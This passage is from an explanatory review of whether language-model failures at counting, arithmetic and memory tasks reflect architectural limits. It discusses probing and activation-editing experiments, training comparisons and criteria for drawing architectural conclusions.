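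The comparison shows that an architecture can make a procedure much easier to extend, but not that transformers can't learn to extend it. The successful network's design supplied a large part of the answer by allowing only local updates. The transformers had only a few thousand weights and one training method, so the evidence supports a claim only about networks trained this way. Missing knowledge of the single step can't explain the failure, at least at the sizes used in training. The transformers also didn't have to remember a growing list of values, because the grid held the complete state.

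### Reading the count inside a model

Scores don't show whether a model lost a value or kept it but didn't use it, so researchers look for the value inside the model with a probe. A probe is a simple classifier or formula that they fit to the model's activations to predict something they already know.

Dai and Fan fitted linear probes to predict the number of items in a row of identical items, using the internal activations of six open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. When the row was short enough for the model to count, a probe in the early layers gave the exact number, after rounding, 69% to 96% of the time. Accuracy was 20 to 50 percentage points lower at the last layer.

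Beyond each model's counting limit, the reading in the earliest layer probed still rose with the true count, but by only 0.3 to 0.5 per extra item in five models and 0.06 in the sixth. In the last layer, the reading fell as the number of items rose. Dai and Fan conclude that the early layers still carry a signal of the count's size, but the later layers no longer turn it into an exact answer.

This suggests a problem with using information as well as storing it. Past the limit, no layer gave the exact count more than 11% of the time, which is less often than the models' own answers were right, so we can't say that the models still knew the number. The n-back results show a failure of use more clearly, because Gong's classifier recognised most of the lures that fooled the models.

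### Testing whether the model uses what the probe finds

A successful probe shows that the information is present, but it doesn't show that the model uses it. Dai and Fan tested this by editing the activations to change the count that a probe could read at the final token. The answer almost never changed, even when the edit was large, so the model wasn't using the count the probe had found there.

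Shifting the model's internal count at every item's position, about halfway through the layers, changed the answer in three of the six models, by 0.2 to 0.5 for each unit of shift. Beyond the counting limit, this edit had almost no effect. It never had a clear effect in the other three models, so the evidence for them is still only correlational.

The most informative edit replaced the activations of the last 8 to 12 items in one row with those from a row of a different length. The researchers then added more items and asked for the total. Suppose the original row had 20 items, the other row had 30, and the researchers added 5. A model that counted from the text would answer 25, while one that continued from the transplanted activations would answer 35. In held-out tests, gpt-oss-20b gave exactly the total expected from the transplanted activations in 10 of 13 cases, Gemma 4 26B in 9 of 20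 and gpt-oss-120b in 7 of 18. Control edits that put back the row's own activations changed nothing. These models therefore carry a running count forward internally, at least within the range they can handle.

In a row of identical items, the count and the length of the text rise together, so a probe for one may really detect the other. Dai and Fan checked this by mixing the target items with different ones, and found that the count and the length had separate, nearly independent signals. A probe can also fit noise when the activations contain more numbers than there are examples, so they tested theirs on counts left out of the fitting. A linear probe that finds nothing doesn't prove that the information is absent, because the network may store it in a more complicated form.

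A probe's result applies only to the trained weights it was run on. Bai and colleagues' linear probe recovered the running sum much less accurately from the network that failed after ordinary training than from the one that succeeded, although both had the same architecture. Someone who had probed only the failed network might have concluded that a transformer can't represent the running sum. Missing or unused information inside a model is not, on its own, evidence of an architectural limit.

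### Conditions for an architectural conclusion

A proof that a network can't do a computation is enough to blame the failure on its architecture if the proof covers the network's actual depth, precision and input length under the test conditions. The circuit theorems nearly provide this for answers given without written steps, but they don't establish when a particular network must fail.

Without a proof, experiments can still make an architectural cause likely. They need to meet four conditions:

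1. The failure persists with different prompts and ample output space, and ordinary slips at each step don't account for it.
2. Several training methods fail, including one that teaches the intermediate values directly, at different network sizes and from different random starting weights.
3. A network that differs only in the suspected component succeeds after the same training on the same data.
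4. Changing that component moves the limit in the direction that the explanation predicts.

Merrill and colleagues' comparison shows what the third condition requires at a realistic scale. They trained a model with 7 billion weights in nearly the same way as the transformer Olmo 3, but with recurrent layers in place of three quarters of the attention layers. The hybrid reached the same score on the MMLU knowledge test with 49% fewer training tokens.

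The long-context results show why architectures need to be compared under closely matched conditions. On RULER, a test of long texts, the hybrid scored 85.0 at 64,000 tokens and the transformer 70.9. But the hybrid's best score also relied on a different method of adapting the model to long texts. When both used the same method, the hybrid scored 76.9, and its lead shrank from 14.1 points to 6.0. At 4,000 tokens, the transformer was ahead by 3 points. Merrill and colleagues also changed some other training settings, so the comparison is close but not exact. It supports the claim that architecture affects performance on long texts, but doesn't show that a transformer can't reach the same score.

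The table applies these standards to the evidence.

| Evidence | Claim it supports | What an architectural claim would still need |
|---|---|---|
| One-layer networks on n-back (Gong) | One attention layer without further processing has a real limit | Nothing for that design; it doesn't extend to deeper models |
| Pretrained models on n-back (Gong) | These 15 models often fail to use information that they have | Retraining, since two layers are enough for the task |
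| Four-digit multiplication (Bai and colleagues) | Ordinary training fails in these small networks | The success of a two-layer network refutes it at this length |
| Repeated grid updates (Wei) | Small transformers trained this way don't extend to longer numbers | Larger transformers and other training methods |
| Transformer and hybrid (Merrill and colleagues) | The design affects scores on long texts | A working-memory task with load and length controlled |
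| Counting identical items (Dai and Fan) | These models lose count at different lengths | Training aimed at counting, and a matched alternative design |
| Sums of products (Patil and colleagues) | Seven models fail in this test | A check of the output limit, then retraining |
| Determinants (Agarwal and colleagues) | Some models fail at 5×5 | Perfect scores by two models refute it at this size |

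Only the one-layer result fully supports blaming the architecture at a size researchers tested, and no current language model has one layer. For the other tasks, the evidence is about particular models or training methods, or shows that a transformer can succeed.

Someone who tests a commercial model through its public interface usually can't retrain it or look inside it, so they can establish only that this model fails under these settings. But one more experiment may be enough to check a claim that no transformer can do the task. The tester can give the same problems to the strongest transformer available, with the same restrictions on tools and written steps.
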